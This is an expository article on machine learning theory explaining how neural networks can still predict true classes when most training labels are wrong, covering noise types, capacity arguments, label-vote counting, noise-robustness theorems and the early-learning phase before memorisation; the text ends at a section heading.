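# Inductive biases that may help neural networks generalise from heavily corrupted labels

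## Corrupted labels, memorisation and the idea of an inductive bias

Neural networks that classify images or texts learn from examples labelled by people or software, and some of those labels are wrong. A large network can fit nearly all of the wrong labels in its training set. Yet these networks often predict the true classes of new examples well above chance, sometimes even when most of the training labels were wrong. Researchers usually explain this by an inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learning method prefer some of the functions that fit its training data over others. Proposed biases include the order in which a network fits its examples, the design of its layers and its earlier training on other data.

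### Learning from labelled examples

In supervised classification, a learning algorithm receives inputs paired with labels and returns a classifier, a function that assigns one of K classes to any input. CIFAR-10, a standard test bed, has 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) distinguishes a classifier's training error from its true risk. The training error of a classifier $h$ is the share of training examples it gets wrong. Its true risk is the probability $P[h(X) \neq Y]$ that it misclassifies a new example from the same source. The difference between the two is the generalisation gap.

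For an input $x$, a network outputs a probability for each class. The cross-entropy loss on one training example is $-\log p(\tilde{y} \mid x)$, where $\tilde{y}$ is the label listed in the training set. Equal probabilities over ten classes give a loss of about 2.3, and a probability of 0.01 on the listed label gives 4.6. The formula does not depend on whether the listed label is correct. If a photograph of a dog is labelled "ship", a confident prediction of "dog" gives a large loss, which falls only as the probability of "ship" rises.

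Gradient descent reduces the average loss $L$ by repeatedly taking a small step against its gradient, $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$, where $\theta$ denotes all the network's parameters and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Computing the gradient over the whole training set at every step is slow, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small random batch, often of about a hundred examples. One pass through the training set is called an epoch, and a training run may last hundreds of epochs.

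### Kinds of noise, and two meanings of "80%"

In controlled studies of label noise, researchers usually take a dataset with good labels and relabel a fraction of the training examples, called the corruption rate, by some rule. An example's true class is its clean label, and the possibly wrong label used in training is its noisy label. Test labels stay clean, so clean test accuracy measures how well the network predicts the true classes.

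Under symmetric noise, the replacement label is drawn uniformly at random, regardless of the input. Under class-dependent, or asymmetric, noise, the chance of each wrong label depends on the true class. For example, Li, Socher and Hoi (2020), in their paper on *DivideMix*, a method for training on noisy labels, relabel deer as horses and swap the labels of dogs and cats to imitate real annotation errors. Under both kinds of noise, the noisy label is independent of the input given the true class: $P(\tilde{y} \mid x, y) = P(\tilde{y} \mid y)$.

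Instance-dependent noise breaks that condition. Suppose annotators mislabel cats as dogs whenever the photograph is dark. Darkness then predicts the error, so a network can learn the rule and repeat the mistake on new dark photographs. A bias towards general patterns and against individual exceptions gives little protection, because the errors themselves follow a general pattern. Most experiments with very high corruption rates use symmetric noise, and their results may not carry over to human labels whose errors depend on the input.

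Studies define symmetric noise in two ways, so the same quoted percentage can mean different amounts of corruption. Under the all-class convention, the new label is drawn uniformly from all $K$ classes, including the true one, so a corruption rate of $p$ leaves a fraction $p(K-1)/K$ of labels wrong. With ten classes and 80% of examples relabelled, 8% of all examples get their true label back by chance, which leaves 72% of labels wrong and 28% correct. Under the wrong-class convention, the draw excludes the true class, so relabelling 80% of examples leaves 80% of labels wrong and 20% correct.

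At a corruption rate of 100%, the two conventions give very different results. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, trained the same small network both ways on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. All-class relabelling gave 10.1% clean test accuracy, which is chance level. Wrong-class relabelling gave 0.5%, far below chance, because when no 7 is ever labelled "7", the network learns to recognise a 7 well enough to avoid that answer.

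### Networks fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every training label with a random one and trained standard image classifiers with the same settings as before. On CIFAR-10, a small version of Inception, a convolutional network, reached 100% training accuracy on the random labels and 9.78% test accuracy. With the true labels and no explicit regularisation (no added penalty or data manipulation meant to curb overfitting), the same network also reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy was 85.75%. A fully connected network with three hidden layers also reached 100% training accuracy in both cases, with test accuracy of 52.39% for true labels and 10.48% for random ones.

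The result also held on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. A larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels there without any retuning. With two common regularisers, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and dropout (random silencing of units during training), it still fitted 91.18%. The one exception on CIFAR-10 was AlexNet, an older convolutional design, which failed to converge on random labels with weight decay. The networks also fitted images of random pixels, so even a convolutional architecture does not prevent a network from fitting noise.

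The intermediate cases matter most for heavily corrupted labels. Zhang and colleagues relabelled each CIFAR-10 image with probability $p$ under the all-class convention, varying $p$ from 0 to 1. The networks fitted every version of the training set perfectly, but their test error rose steadily towards 90% as $p$ increased. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the networks learn the remaining signal and fit the rest by brute force.

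Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, give exact figures for a similar set-up, also under the all-class convention. Every network in the table reached at least 99.99% training accuracy on its corrupted labels. The test accuracies on uncorrupted data are modest by modern standards because Ketha and Ramaswamy left out the usual regularisers.

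| Corruption rate | Labels actually wrong | Clean test accuracy, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Clean test accuracy, fully connected network on MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 80.0% | 97.9% |
| 20% | 18% | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 40% | 36% | 51.5% | 73.3% |
| 60% | 54% | 34.5% | 54.2% |
| 80% | 72% | 20.0% | 32.1% |

The values in both columns fall roughly in line with the share of correct labels. At 80% corruption, the networks still score two to three times the 10% expected by chance, so they do generalise, but they are far from classifying well.

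### Why capacity cannot be the explanation

Classical learning theory explains generalisation by limited capacity, which is roughly how flexibly a class of functions can fit arbitrary labels. If capacity is low relative to the number of training examples, then with high probability training error is close to true risk for every function in the class at once, including the one the algorithm returns.

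Large networks do not look like low-capacity classes. The small Inception network has about 1.65 million parameters for 50,000 images, and Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with only $2n + d$ weights can represent any labelling of $n$ points in $d$ dimensions. For their cropped CIFAR-10 images, that is about 102,000 weights. But gradient descent might reach only a small, well-behaved subset of the functions a network can represent. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) defines effective capacity as the set of all functions that a given training procedure returns for at least one dataset.

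Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why the random-label experiment rules out low effective capacity. If capacity were low, training error would stay close to the true risk, which is 90% for every classifier when labels are random over ten classes. Training error instead fell to zero, so the set of classifiers that training can reach must be large, and this set is the same when the labels are true. The small Inception network has a generalisation gap of about 14 percentage points with true labels and about 90 with random labels. A quantity that depends only on the architecture and the training procedure cannot account for that difference.

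Several standard measures fail for this reason. Rademacher complexity, for instance, is the average over random signs $\sigma_i = \pm 1$ of the best match that any function in the class achieves:

$$R = \operatorname{average}_{\sigma}\; \max_{h}\; \frac{\sigma_1 h(x_1) + \dots + \sigma_n h(x_n)}{n}$$

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can fit random signs, which is almost what the random-label test measures. If the class can fit any signs, its complexity is close to 1, the maximum for outputs between −1 and 1, and the resulting bound on the generalisation gap is trivial. Uniform stability, which measures how much the output of training can change when one example changes, does not depend on the labels either.

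None of this refutes the classical theorems or bounds that take the data into account. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that low capacity is necessary for a guarantee that holds over all possible data distributions, but that a method can do well on particular distributions without such a guarantee. The argument does refute the explanation that networks generalise because they are too inflexible to do otherwise.

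With heavy label noise, the gap between training and test error is no longer a useful measure of generalisation, so clean test accuracy is the better one to use. If 72% of labels are wrong, even a perfect classifier has 72% error on freshly drawn noisy labels. A network that has fitted its whole training set has zero training error, so its gap on noisy labels is at least 72 points, however much it has learned about the true classes.

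### From capacity to preference

Interpolation means fitting every training label, including the wrong ones. Many functions interpolate any given training set, and some of them are useless. For example, a network trained on the true training labels together with random labels for the test images would fit the training set but score at chance on the test set. Ordinary training does not produce such a network, and this needs an explanation.

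An inductive bias can be a restriction, which excludes some functions altogether, or a preference, which favours some of those that remain. Since the networks can fit any labels, preferences must explain most of their generalisation. Explicit regularisers express a preference, but they explain little of it. Turning off both weight decay and random cropping, which varies the training images, lowered the small Inception network's test accuracy only from 89.05% to 85.75%. The remaining candidates are implicit regularisation, which is a preference that comes from the training algorithm and not from a penalty in the loss, and any preferences that come from the architecture and the starting parameters.

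For linear models, the inductive bias of SGD can be derived exactly. Each SGD step adds a multiple of some training input to the weight vector $w$, so if $w$ starts at zero, it stays a weighted sum of the training inputs, $w = X^{T}\alpha$. Fitting the training labels exactly also requires $Xw = y$. When the training inputs are linearly independent, only one weight vector meets both conditions, and it has the smallest norm of all those that fit the labels exactly. SGD therefore favours the smallest-norm solution even though the loss has no term for the norm. Zhang and colleagues applied the same idea to transformed inputs with a kernel method, which fit the MNIST training labels exactly and had a test error of 1.2%.

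But a small norm was a poor guide to generalisation. When Zhang and colleagues preprocessed the images with wavelets, test error halved to 0.6% while the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390. Sterkenburg and colleagues object more generally that many accounts identify a property of the functions that training favours, such as simplicity, and treat generalisation as explained, although no theorem connects the property to low true risk. A full explanation must show both that training has a preference and that this preference favours functions that predict the true classes.

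### Three outcomes and one test

"Generalising from corrupted labels" can refer to three different measurements, and an explanation of one need not explain the others.

Early-stopped accuracy is clean test accuracy at an intermediate point in training, usually the best epoch. It is often high because networks tend to predict true labels for a while before they fit the wrong ones. Li and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs under the all-class convention and compared its accuracy at the best epoch with its average over the last ten. These were 86.8% and 82.7% at 20% corruption, 79.4% and 57.9% at 50%, 62.9% and 26.1% at 80%, and 42.7% and 16.8% at 90%. The best-epoch figures are somewhat optimistic, because picking that epoch requires clean test labels, which a practitioner with a corrupted dataset may not have.

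Accuracy after interpolation is clean test accuracy once the network has fitted every wrong label. Long training does not guarantee that it has. Baygorrea and Gomes counted a run as interpolating when it matched 99.9% of the noisy training labels, and none of the corrupted runs in their main experiment reached that threshold in 200 epochs. They also tracked memorisation directly. In the strict sense, memorisation means fitting wrong labels of individual examples that no general rule predicts. They measured it as the share of mislabelled training examples for which the network outputs the wrong label it was given. Some of these matches may not reflect memorisation, because a network that has memorised nothing will still match some wrong labels by chance.

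Latent generalisation is the clean test accuracy of a probe, a simple classifier built on the outputs of a network's hidden layers. It can be much higher than the accuracy of the network's own output.

Ketha and Ramaswamy's fully connected MNIST network, trained at 80% label corruption, scored above 90% at its best epoch but about 32% when fully trained. A probe on the later layers of the fully trained network scored above 80%. But a probe on an untrained network with random weights did at least as well here, so the probe result is not evidence that training on the corrupted labels built useful features.

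Any mechanism offered as an explanation for generalisation under heavy corruption should be tested on whether it still helps when most labels are wrong. With ten classes and the all-class convention, wrong labels become the majority only above a corruption rate of about 56%. Experiments at 20%, 40% or even 50% leave a correct majority, and a mechanism that works at those rates may depend on that majority. The test suits symmetric noise best, because symmetric noise spreads errors over all the other classes, so the correct label can remain the most common even when most labels are wrong. If instead more than half of all deer are labelled "horse", a method that extracts the main pattern in the labels will learn the error. At 80% symmetric corruption under the all-class convention, 28% of labels are still correct, and a mechanism that passes the test must rely on those.

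## How much of the true pattern corrupted labels still contain

Symmetric noise can leave the correct label more common than any other, even when most labels are wrong. A learner that pools the labels of many similar inputs can then still find the true class. Much simpler methods than neural networks also benefit from this, so the special properties of networks are needed to explain only the generalisation that averaging can't account for.

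### Counting votes among similar images

In a ten-class dataset with 90% of the images relabelled under the all-class convention, an image keeps its original label with probability 0.10 and gets it back by chance with probability 0.09. Its label is therefore correct with probability 0.19, while each of the nine wrong classes has probability 0.09. The true class is still about twice as likely as any other class.

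In a sample of $n$ labels from images of one class, each label increases the true class's lead over a given wrong class by one with probability 0.19, decreases it by one with probability 0.09, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The expected lead is $0.10n$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.27n}$. At about 240 labels, the expected lead equals three standard deviations. The chance that this wrong class gets at least as many labels as the true class is then roughly 0.1%, and the chance that any of the nine wrong classes does is about 1%.

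The number of labels needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap in label frequency between the true class and the other classes. Under the all-class convention, that gap equals the share of examples that are not relabelled.

| Corruption rate (all-class) | Probability of the true class | Probability of each rival | Labels for a lead of three standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.05 | 13 |
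| 80% | 0.28 | 0.08 | 72 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.09 | 243 |
| 99% | 0.109 | 0.099 | about 18,700 |

The calculation assumes that the images are already correctly grouped. A network has to work out the groups using only the pixels and mostly wrong labels. How well it does this depends on its inductive bias, which therefore affects how much of the labels' available signal it uses.

### What theory guarantees

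Random relabelling also preserves the ranking of classifiers. Suppose a classifier has clean error $R$, and the corruption rate is $p$ under the all-class convention. With probability $p$, the noisy label is a uniform draw, which any prediction misses with probability $(K-1)/K$. Otherwise the label is the true one, which the classifier misses with probability $R$. Together these give

$$\text{noisy error} = (1-p)\,R + p\,\frac{K-1}{K}.$$

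With ten classes and $p = 0.9$, a perfect classifier has 81% error on noisy labels and random guessing has 90%. A classifier with lower clean error always has lower noisy error, so a learner with unlimited data could train on the noisy labels as if they were clean. But the noise makes every difference in error between classifiers ten times smaller, and smaller differences take more data to detect.

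Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, sets out the two-class case, which goes back to work by Angluin and Laird in 1988. Each label flips with probability $\eta < 1/2$, and the learner picks the classifier that disagrees with the fewest training labels from a finite set $H$ that contains the true rule. Its clean error is below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the number of examples $m$ satisfies

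$$m \geq \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2(1-2\eta)^2}\,\ln\frac{2|H|}{\delta}.$$

The noise enters through the factor $1/(1-2\eta)^2$. At a flip rate of 45%, it multiplies the required number of examples by 100.

For any number of classes, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved a limit theorem and applied it to neural networks. Let $r$ be the probability that a label is wrong, under the wrong-class convention. Let $p_k(x)$ be the probability that input $x$ truly belongs to class $k$, and $q_k(x)$ the probability that its noisy label is $k$. Then

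$$q_k(x) = \left(1 - r - \frac{r}{K-1}\right)p_k(x) + \frac{r}{K-1}.$$

The factor in front of $p_k(x)$ is positive whenever $r < (K-1)/K$, so the most probable true class is also the most probable noisy label. The theorem applies to classifiers whose estimates of $q_k$ are consistent, meaning that their average absolute error tends to zero as the training set grows. When $r$ is below this threshold, such a classifier approaches the lowest possible clean error. With ten classes, the threshold is 90% wrong labels. Under the all-class convention, 90% of labels are wrong only when every label is random.

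Priebe and colleagues extend the result to networks by relying on earlier proofs that certain networks are consistent. Most of these proofs cover networks with fewer parameters than training examples. One covers larger networks, but only if the starting parameters, step size and number of training steps are suitably chosen. In the experiments, which did not enforce consistency, convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 lost accuracy only slowly until the share of wrong labels approached 90%.

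The theorem is asymptotic, so it does not predict accuracy for a training set of 50,000 images. It also does not apply to a network that has memorised its labels and is just as confident on new images. If the classes do not overlap, a consistent network at 90% corruption must output probabilities near 0.19 for the true class and 0.09 for each other class, whereas the memorising network gives one class a probability near 1.

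Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, supply a result for finite samples. They define the relative signal strength at an input as

$$M(x) = \min_j \frac{\max_i q_i(x) - q_j(x)}{\max_i p_i(x) - p_j(x)},$$

which compares the lead of the top class under noisy labels with its lead under clean labels. Under symmetric noise with the all-class convention, $M(x)$ equals $1-p$ everywhere, or 0.1 at 90% corruption. Where the noise has changed the most probable class, it is zero. Suppose $M(x)$ exceeds $\kappa$ on all but a fraction $u$ of inputs. The classifier with the fewest training errors then has an expected clean error above the optimum of at most about

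$$u + \frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{V}{n}},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors and assuming that the class of functions contains the best classifier for the noisy labels. Here $V$ measures the capacity of the class. Zhu and colleagues also proved a lower bound of nearly the same form, so no method that sees only the noisy labels can do much better in the worst case. With $\kappa = 0.1$, the learner needs 100 times as much data to bring the second term back to its noise-free value.

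This bound is of little use for large networks, because $V$ is too large relative to $n$. If a network can fit any labelling, the solution with the fewest training errors is one that fits every wrong label. When Zhu and colleagues trained a 50-layer residual network directly on noisy CIFAR-10 labels, its accuracy fell steadily as the noise increased, well before the noise reached the theoretical threshold.

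### One clean label among a hundred random ones

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept the number of clean labels fixed and, for each one, added $\alpha$ examples with labels drawn uniformly from all classes. At $\alpha = 100$ with ten classes, one label in 101 is correct by design and about ten more are correct by chance. About 10.9% of the labels are therefore correct, compared with 10% if all the labels were random.

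On MNIST at $\alpha = 100$, a network with four convolutional layers still reached 91% clean test accuracy, while a perceptron, which has no hidden layers, reached 40%. As $\alpha$ rose, accuracy fell quickly for the perceptron, more slowly for fully connected networks with one, two or four hidden layers, and most slowly for the convolutional network. On CIFAR-10, a 101-layer residual network reached 85% at $\alpha = 10$, where about 82% of labels are wrong, and it lost accuracy more slowly than convolutional networks with four or six layers. On ImageNet at $\alpha = 5$, where about 83% of labels are wrong, the true class was among the network's five highest-ranked guesses for 70% of images (top-5 accuracy). Rolnick and colleagues kept the best of several learning rates at each noise level, which may make these figures slightly too high.

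The perceptron and the convolutional network learned from labels with the same amount of signal, yet their accuracies differ by 51 percentage points. Averaging explains why a network can succeed at $\alpha = 100$, but the difference in accuracy must come from the networks.

These accuracies are far higher than those of the corrupted networks in Zhang and colleagues' experiments or in Ketha and Ramaswamy's. Two features of the design help to explain why, and the first is the number of clean labels. Randomly relabelling 99% of MNIST's 60,000 training images, as is usual, leaves 600 labels untouched and gives about 5,940 other images their correct label by chance. Diluting the full dataset at $\alpha = 100$ gives the same corruption rate but keeps all 60,000 clean labels and adds six million random ones. Each class then has about 606,000 labels, far more than the roughly 18,700 needed by the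 vote count above. Ordinary relabelling leaves only 6,000 per class, which is too few even for a learner that knows exactly which images belong together. The experiment therefore shows that networks can tolerate a high proportion of wrong labels when they also have plenty of correct ones.

The other feature is that Rolnick and colleagues made most of the noisy examples by reusing the same images, so each image appears once with its correct label and about $\alpha$ times with random ones. A network gives a single prediction for a given image, so it cannot fit all these conflicting labels, which hinders memorisation. Learning each image's most common label would not work either. At $\alpha = 100$, the true label appears about 11 times per image and each wrong label about 10 times, with a standard deviation of 3, so some wrong label is usually the most common. The network therefore has to pool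 labels across images. Because it cannot interpolate the training labels, its accuracy does not measure generalisation after interpolation.

To check whether repeating images affected accuracy, Rolnick and colleagues trained a convolutional network with 2,500 clean MNIST labels and took the noisy examples either from those same 2,500 images or, without repetition, from the rest of the dataset. Accuracy was essentially identical. The version without repetition cannot go beyond $\alpha = 23$ because the dataset has only 57,500 other images. The check makes it unlikely that repetition produced the main result, but it does not establish how the network would perform once it had fitted every wrong label.

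With more noise, the networks also needed more clean data. To reach 90% on MNIST, the convolutional network needed about 2,000 clean labels at $\alpha = 10$ and about 10,000 at $\alpha = 50$. Beyond this threshold, accuracy soon levelled off. The vote count predicts almost the same increase. The true class's share of the labels exceeds every other class's by $1/(1+\alpha)$, so the total number of labels needed grows as $(1+\alpha)^2$. Since there are $1+\alpha$ labels for each clean one, the number of clean labels needed grows as $1+\alpha$. From $\alpha = 10$ to $\alpha = 50$, the predicted increase is a factor of 4.6, compared with the observed factor of 5.

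### The noisy loss function

Rolnick and colleagues also worked out what the random labels do to the loss on average. Let $\hat{y}_k(x)$ be the probability that the network gives to class $k$, and let $y$ be the true class. A training label is a guaranteed clean one with probability $1/(1+\alpha)$, and otherwise a uniform draw from the $K$ classes. Averaging the cross-entropy loss over infinitely many such labels gives

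$$H_\alpha = -\frac{1}{1+\alpha}\big\langle \log \hat{y}_{y}(x)\big\rangle - \frac{\alpha}{K(1+\alpha)}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\langle \log \hat{y}_k(x)\big\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets denote an average over inputs. The first term is the ordinary clean loss, scaled down. The second is smallest when all classes get equal probability, so on average uniform noise pulls predictions towards uncertainty without favouring any wrong class. For each input, $H_\alpha$ is smallest when the true class gets probability $(1+\alpha/K)/(1+\alpha)$ and every rival gets $(\alpha/K)/(1+\alpha)$. At $\alpha = 100$ and $K = 10$, these are 0.109 and 0.099, and the true class still comes first.

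The gradient shows how this affects training. With respect to the scores that the network converts into probabilities, it is

$$\frac{1}{1+\alpha}\,(\hat{y} - e_y) + \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}\,(\hat{y} - u),$$

where $e_y$ puts probability 1 on the true class and $u$ gives every class $1/K$. Rolnick and colleagues describe more noise as shrinking the true gradient without changing its direction. That is exact when predictions are uniform, as they roughly are early in training, because the second term is then zero. Later, the second term holds the network's confidence down.

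When a small convolutional network was trained on MNIST directly with $H_\alpha$ and no noisy labels, its accuracy did not fall as $\alpha$ increased. The damage from real noisy labels in this setting therefore came from sampling, since a finite batch contains an uneven selection of wrong labels. Larger batches reduced the damage.

### When the wrong label is the most common one

Averaging recovers the true class only if that class is the most common noisy label. Zhu and colleagues made this condition exact. When the true classes do not overlap, noise leaves the best classifier unchanged if and only if the true class is the single most likely noisy label at every input. The noise may otherwise depend on the input in any way. When the classes may overlap arbitrarily, only symmetric noise is guaranteed to leave the best classifier unchanged, although the amount of noise may vary between inputs.

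Wrong labels can win the vote by concentrating on a few classes. In *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues, 2022), the wrong labels for each class are spread over $s$ other classes. If the spread is even, the true class has probability $1-r$ and each of these rivals has $r/s$, so the true class leads only while

$$r < \frac{s}{s+1}.$$

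With ten classes and errors spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, the correct label remains the most common until 90% of labels are corrupted. This threshold falls to 83% if the errors are spread over five wrong classes and to 50% if they all go to one, regardless of the total number of classes.

Oyen and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with several methods designed for noisy labels. One of them, CleanLab, removes suspected errors before training. When all the mislabelled images in a class had the same wrong label, its accuracy fell from 83.4% at 40% wrong labels to 21.7% at 60%. When the wrong labels were spread over five other classes, its accuracy was still 81.7% at 60%. If a wrong label is more common than the true one, even a method designed for noisy labels can't tell which of the two is true.

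Rolnick and colleagues fixed $\alpha$ at 20 on MNIST and used a parameter $\delta$ to vary how strongly the wrong labels favoured particular classes. At $\delta = 0$ the noise is uniform, and at $\delta = 1$ the most common wrong label is as likely as the correct one. The convolutional network's accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise except when $\delta$ was near 1. Results were similar whether the favoured wrong class was one that networks easily confuse with the true class, one they seldom confuse with it, or a random one.

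Instance-dependent noise can also concentrate errors in one region of the input space, so that nearly all the labels near some new inputs are wrong. Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018), in *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, studied this by comparing convolutional networks with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts the most common label among the $N$ training examples closest to a new input. If the true class is class 1, this classifier is right with probability

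$$Q = \sum_{n_1 > n_j \text{ for all } j \neq 1} \frac{N!}{n_1!\,n_2!\cdots n_K!}\; q_1^{n_1} q_2^{n_2}\cdots q_K^{n_K},$$

where $n_j$ counts the votes for class $j$ and the sum runs over every count in which class 1 wins. This is the exact form of the vote count at the start of the section.

The networks behaved much as the formula predicted. Their accuracy dropped sharply near 90% corruption under uniform noise, and near 50% when each class was mislabelled as only one other class. Their output probabilities also resembled the mix of labels among nearby training images. At 30% uniform noise on CIFAR-10, for example, that mix is about 73% for the true class and 3% for each of the others. Drory and colleagues used held-out data to stop training early, so the resemblance holds for networks that have not yet memorised their labels.

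One experiment concentrated the noise by splitting each class into clusters of similar images, using the features of a network trained on clean labels, and giving every image in one cluster the same wrong label. On MNIST, accuracy was about 80% with 20% of labels changed this way, but close to 100% with the same share changed at random. In general, concentrated noise on a fraction $\gamma$ of the images leaves an accuracy of about $1-\gamma$, because new images that fall inside a corrupted cluster get the wrong label and the rest get the right one. More data with the same kind of noise would not help, since all the images in a corrupted cluster would still have the same wrong label.

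In tests on simulated two-dimensional data, Oyen and colleagues found that noise aimed at inputs far from the class boundaries did substantial damage with only 10% to 20% of labels wrong. Real annotation errors may be less harmful. CIFAR-10N is a version of CIFAR-10 labelled by human annotators. In its noisiest variant, 40.2% of labels are wrong, but Zhu and colleagues estimated that the most likely human label differs from the true class for at most about 4% of images. Their estimate is approximate because it depends on classifiers fitted to features from a pretrained network.

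Because the vote is among similar images, random labels on unrelated images should do little harm. Rolnick and colleagues added images from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with different classes, to CIFAR-10 and gave the added images random CIFAR-10 labels. Accuracy fell only about half as much as it did with mislabelled CIFAR-10 images. Adding randomly labelled images of white noise did not lower accuracy.

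The nearest-neighbour comparison also suggests that memorisation destroys the benefit of averaging over many labels. A classifier that copies the label of the single closest training example does no averaging, so under symmetric noise its accuracy is roughly the share of correct labels. Baygorrea and Gomes trained their MNIST network with 80% of labels wrong, under the wrong-class convention. Its clean test accuracy was 86.3% at its best epoch but only 20.0% after 200 epochs, when it matched 96% of the wrong labels. With 60% of labels wrong, the accuracies were 94.8% and 43.0%. The labels stayed the same throughout training, so the amount of signal in them cannot explain the drop.

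### When every label is wrong

Beyond the threshold of $(K-1)/K$, the labels become informative again. The factor in front of $p_k(x)$ in Priebe and colleagues' equation turns negative, which makes the true class the least likely label. If all labels are wrong and there are ten classes, the true class has probability 0 and each of the others has 1/9. Labels that name a class the example does not belong to are called complementary labels. *Learning from Complementary Labels* (Ishida, Niu and colleagues, 2017) shows that, with suitable loss functions, these labels alone are enough to estimate a classifier's clean error without bias. *Learning with Biased Complementary Labels* (2017) shows that if some wrong classes are more likely than others, a learner can correct for this using the probability of each wrong label given the true class.

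Baygorrea and Gomes used no such correction, and their MNIST network scored 0.5% after training on all-wrong labels. They also measured how much the test predictions reveal about the true class, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The value was 0.040 after training on all-wrong labels and 0.002 after training on completely random ones. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the network trained on all-wrong labels scored 1.6%, again far below chance.

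A label from a set in which every label is wrong scores 0.046 on this scale, more than twice the 0.020 for a label from a set in which 80% are wrong. The network's predictions were therefore slightly less informative than one training label from an image of the same class. A learner that pooled many of these all-wrong labels could do much better by choosing the class that appears least often, but it would need the information that the labels were wrong.

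## Why networks usually fit correct labels before wrong ones

The late drop in accuracy of Baygorrea and Gomes's MNIST network follows a common pattern. Many networks first learn to predict true classes, even for training examples with wrong labels, and fit the wrong labels only later. Researchers call the first phase early learning. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) shows both phases in a 34-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random. The network at first predicted the true class for many mislabelled images, but eventually memorised their wrong labels.

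The usual explanation is that examples with correct labels push the weights in a shared direction, while the pushes from wrong labels largely cancel out. This effect does not require a deep or convolutional network, but it does depend on conditions that some tasks do not meet.

### Patterns before noise

Arpit and colleagues compared how networks fit real and random data. They trained fully connected networks, with two layers of 4,096 units, for one epoch on MNIST from 100 random starting points, and recorded how often the networks misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, the networks got many examples right in nearly every run and others wrong in nearly every run. When random pixels replaced the images, error rates varied between examples no more than chance would predict. With real images and random labels, they varied slightly more than chance would predict, so the networks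 still found some shared patterns.

In another experiment, Arpit and colleagues gave random labels to 20% to 80% of the training examples. They used the same kind of network on MNIST and small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Validation accuracy peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training labels, then fell. If the random labels came from all ten classes, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, 72% of labels were wrong at the highest corruption rate, so the networks fitted correct labels first even when most labels were wrong.

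They also tracked how complicated the learned functions became. They counted an image as critical if changing its pixels by at most 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 255, could change the predicted class. A high share of critical images means many decision boundaries run close to the data. This share rose sharply as the networks moved from learning real patterns to fitting noise, and it was higher for noisier training sets.

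Regularisation with dropout, especially when combined with training on deliberately perturbed images, hindered the fitting of random labels with little loss of accuracy on real ones. Arpit and colleagues concluded that networks learn simple patterns first. Their experiments establish this order, but not what makes a pattern simple or why gradient descent should find it early.

### How hard each example pushes

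For a network with parameters $\theta$, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i^{T}\,(p_i - y_i).$$

Here $p_i$ lists the network's class probabilities for example $i$. The vector $y_i$ has a 1 for the listed label and 0 elsewhere. The matrix $J_i$ describes how the network's class scores for that example respond to small changes in the parameters. Labels enter the gradient only through $p_i - y_i$.

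Suppose a photograph of a dog is labelled "ship", and the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.90 and "ship" 0.02. The gradient $p - y$ is then 0.90 for "dog" and −0.98 for "ship", so gradient descent on this example strongly lowers the dog score and raises the ship score. With the correct label, the gradient for "dog" would be −0.10, and the example would barely change the scores. An example has a large gradient when the network gives its label a low probability, whether or not the label is right.

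The effect on training is easiest to see with two classes. Suppose 70% of labels are correct and the network starts out giving each class a probability of 0.5. Every example then pushes with strength 0.5. Correct labels push towards the boundary that separates the true classes, and wrong labels push away from it. The net push is

$$0.7 \times 0.5 - 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.20,$$

compared with 0.50 if all labels were correct. Learning starts in the right direction at 40% of its clean strength.

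If the network has learned the true classes and gives the true class probability 0.9 on every training example, the correct examples contribute only $0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.07$, because the network's predictions are already close to their labels. The wrong ones contribute $0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.27$, almost four times as much, so memorisation dominates. The two contributions are equal when the true class gets probability 0.7.

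This shift in the balance would not cause memorisation on its own. If the network could change only along the shared direction, the wrong labels would just hold its confidence near 0.7. But each high-dimensional input also has features of its own, such as the background of one photograph, which the network can use to fit that input's label while barely changing its predictions for other images. At a probability of 0.7, a mislabelled example pushes on its own features with strength 0.7 and a correctly labelled one with strength 0.3.

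### A theorem for a linear classifier

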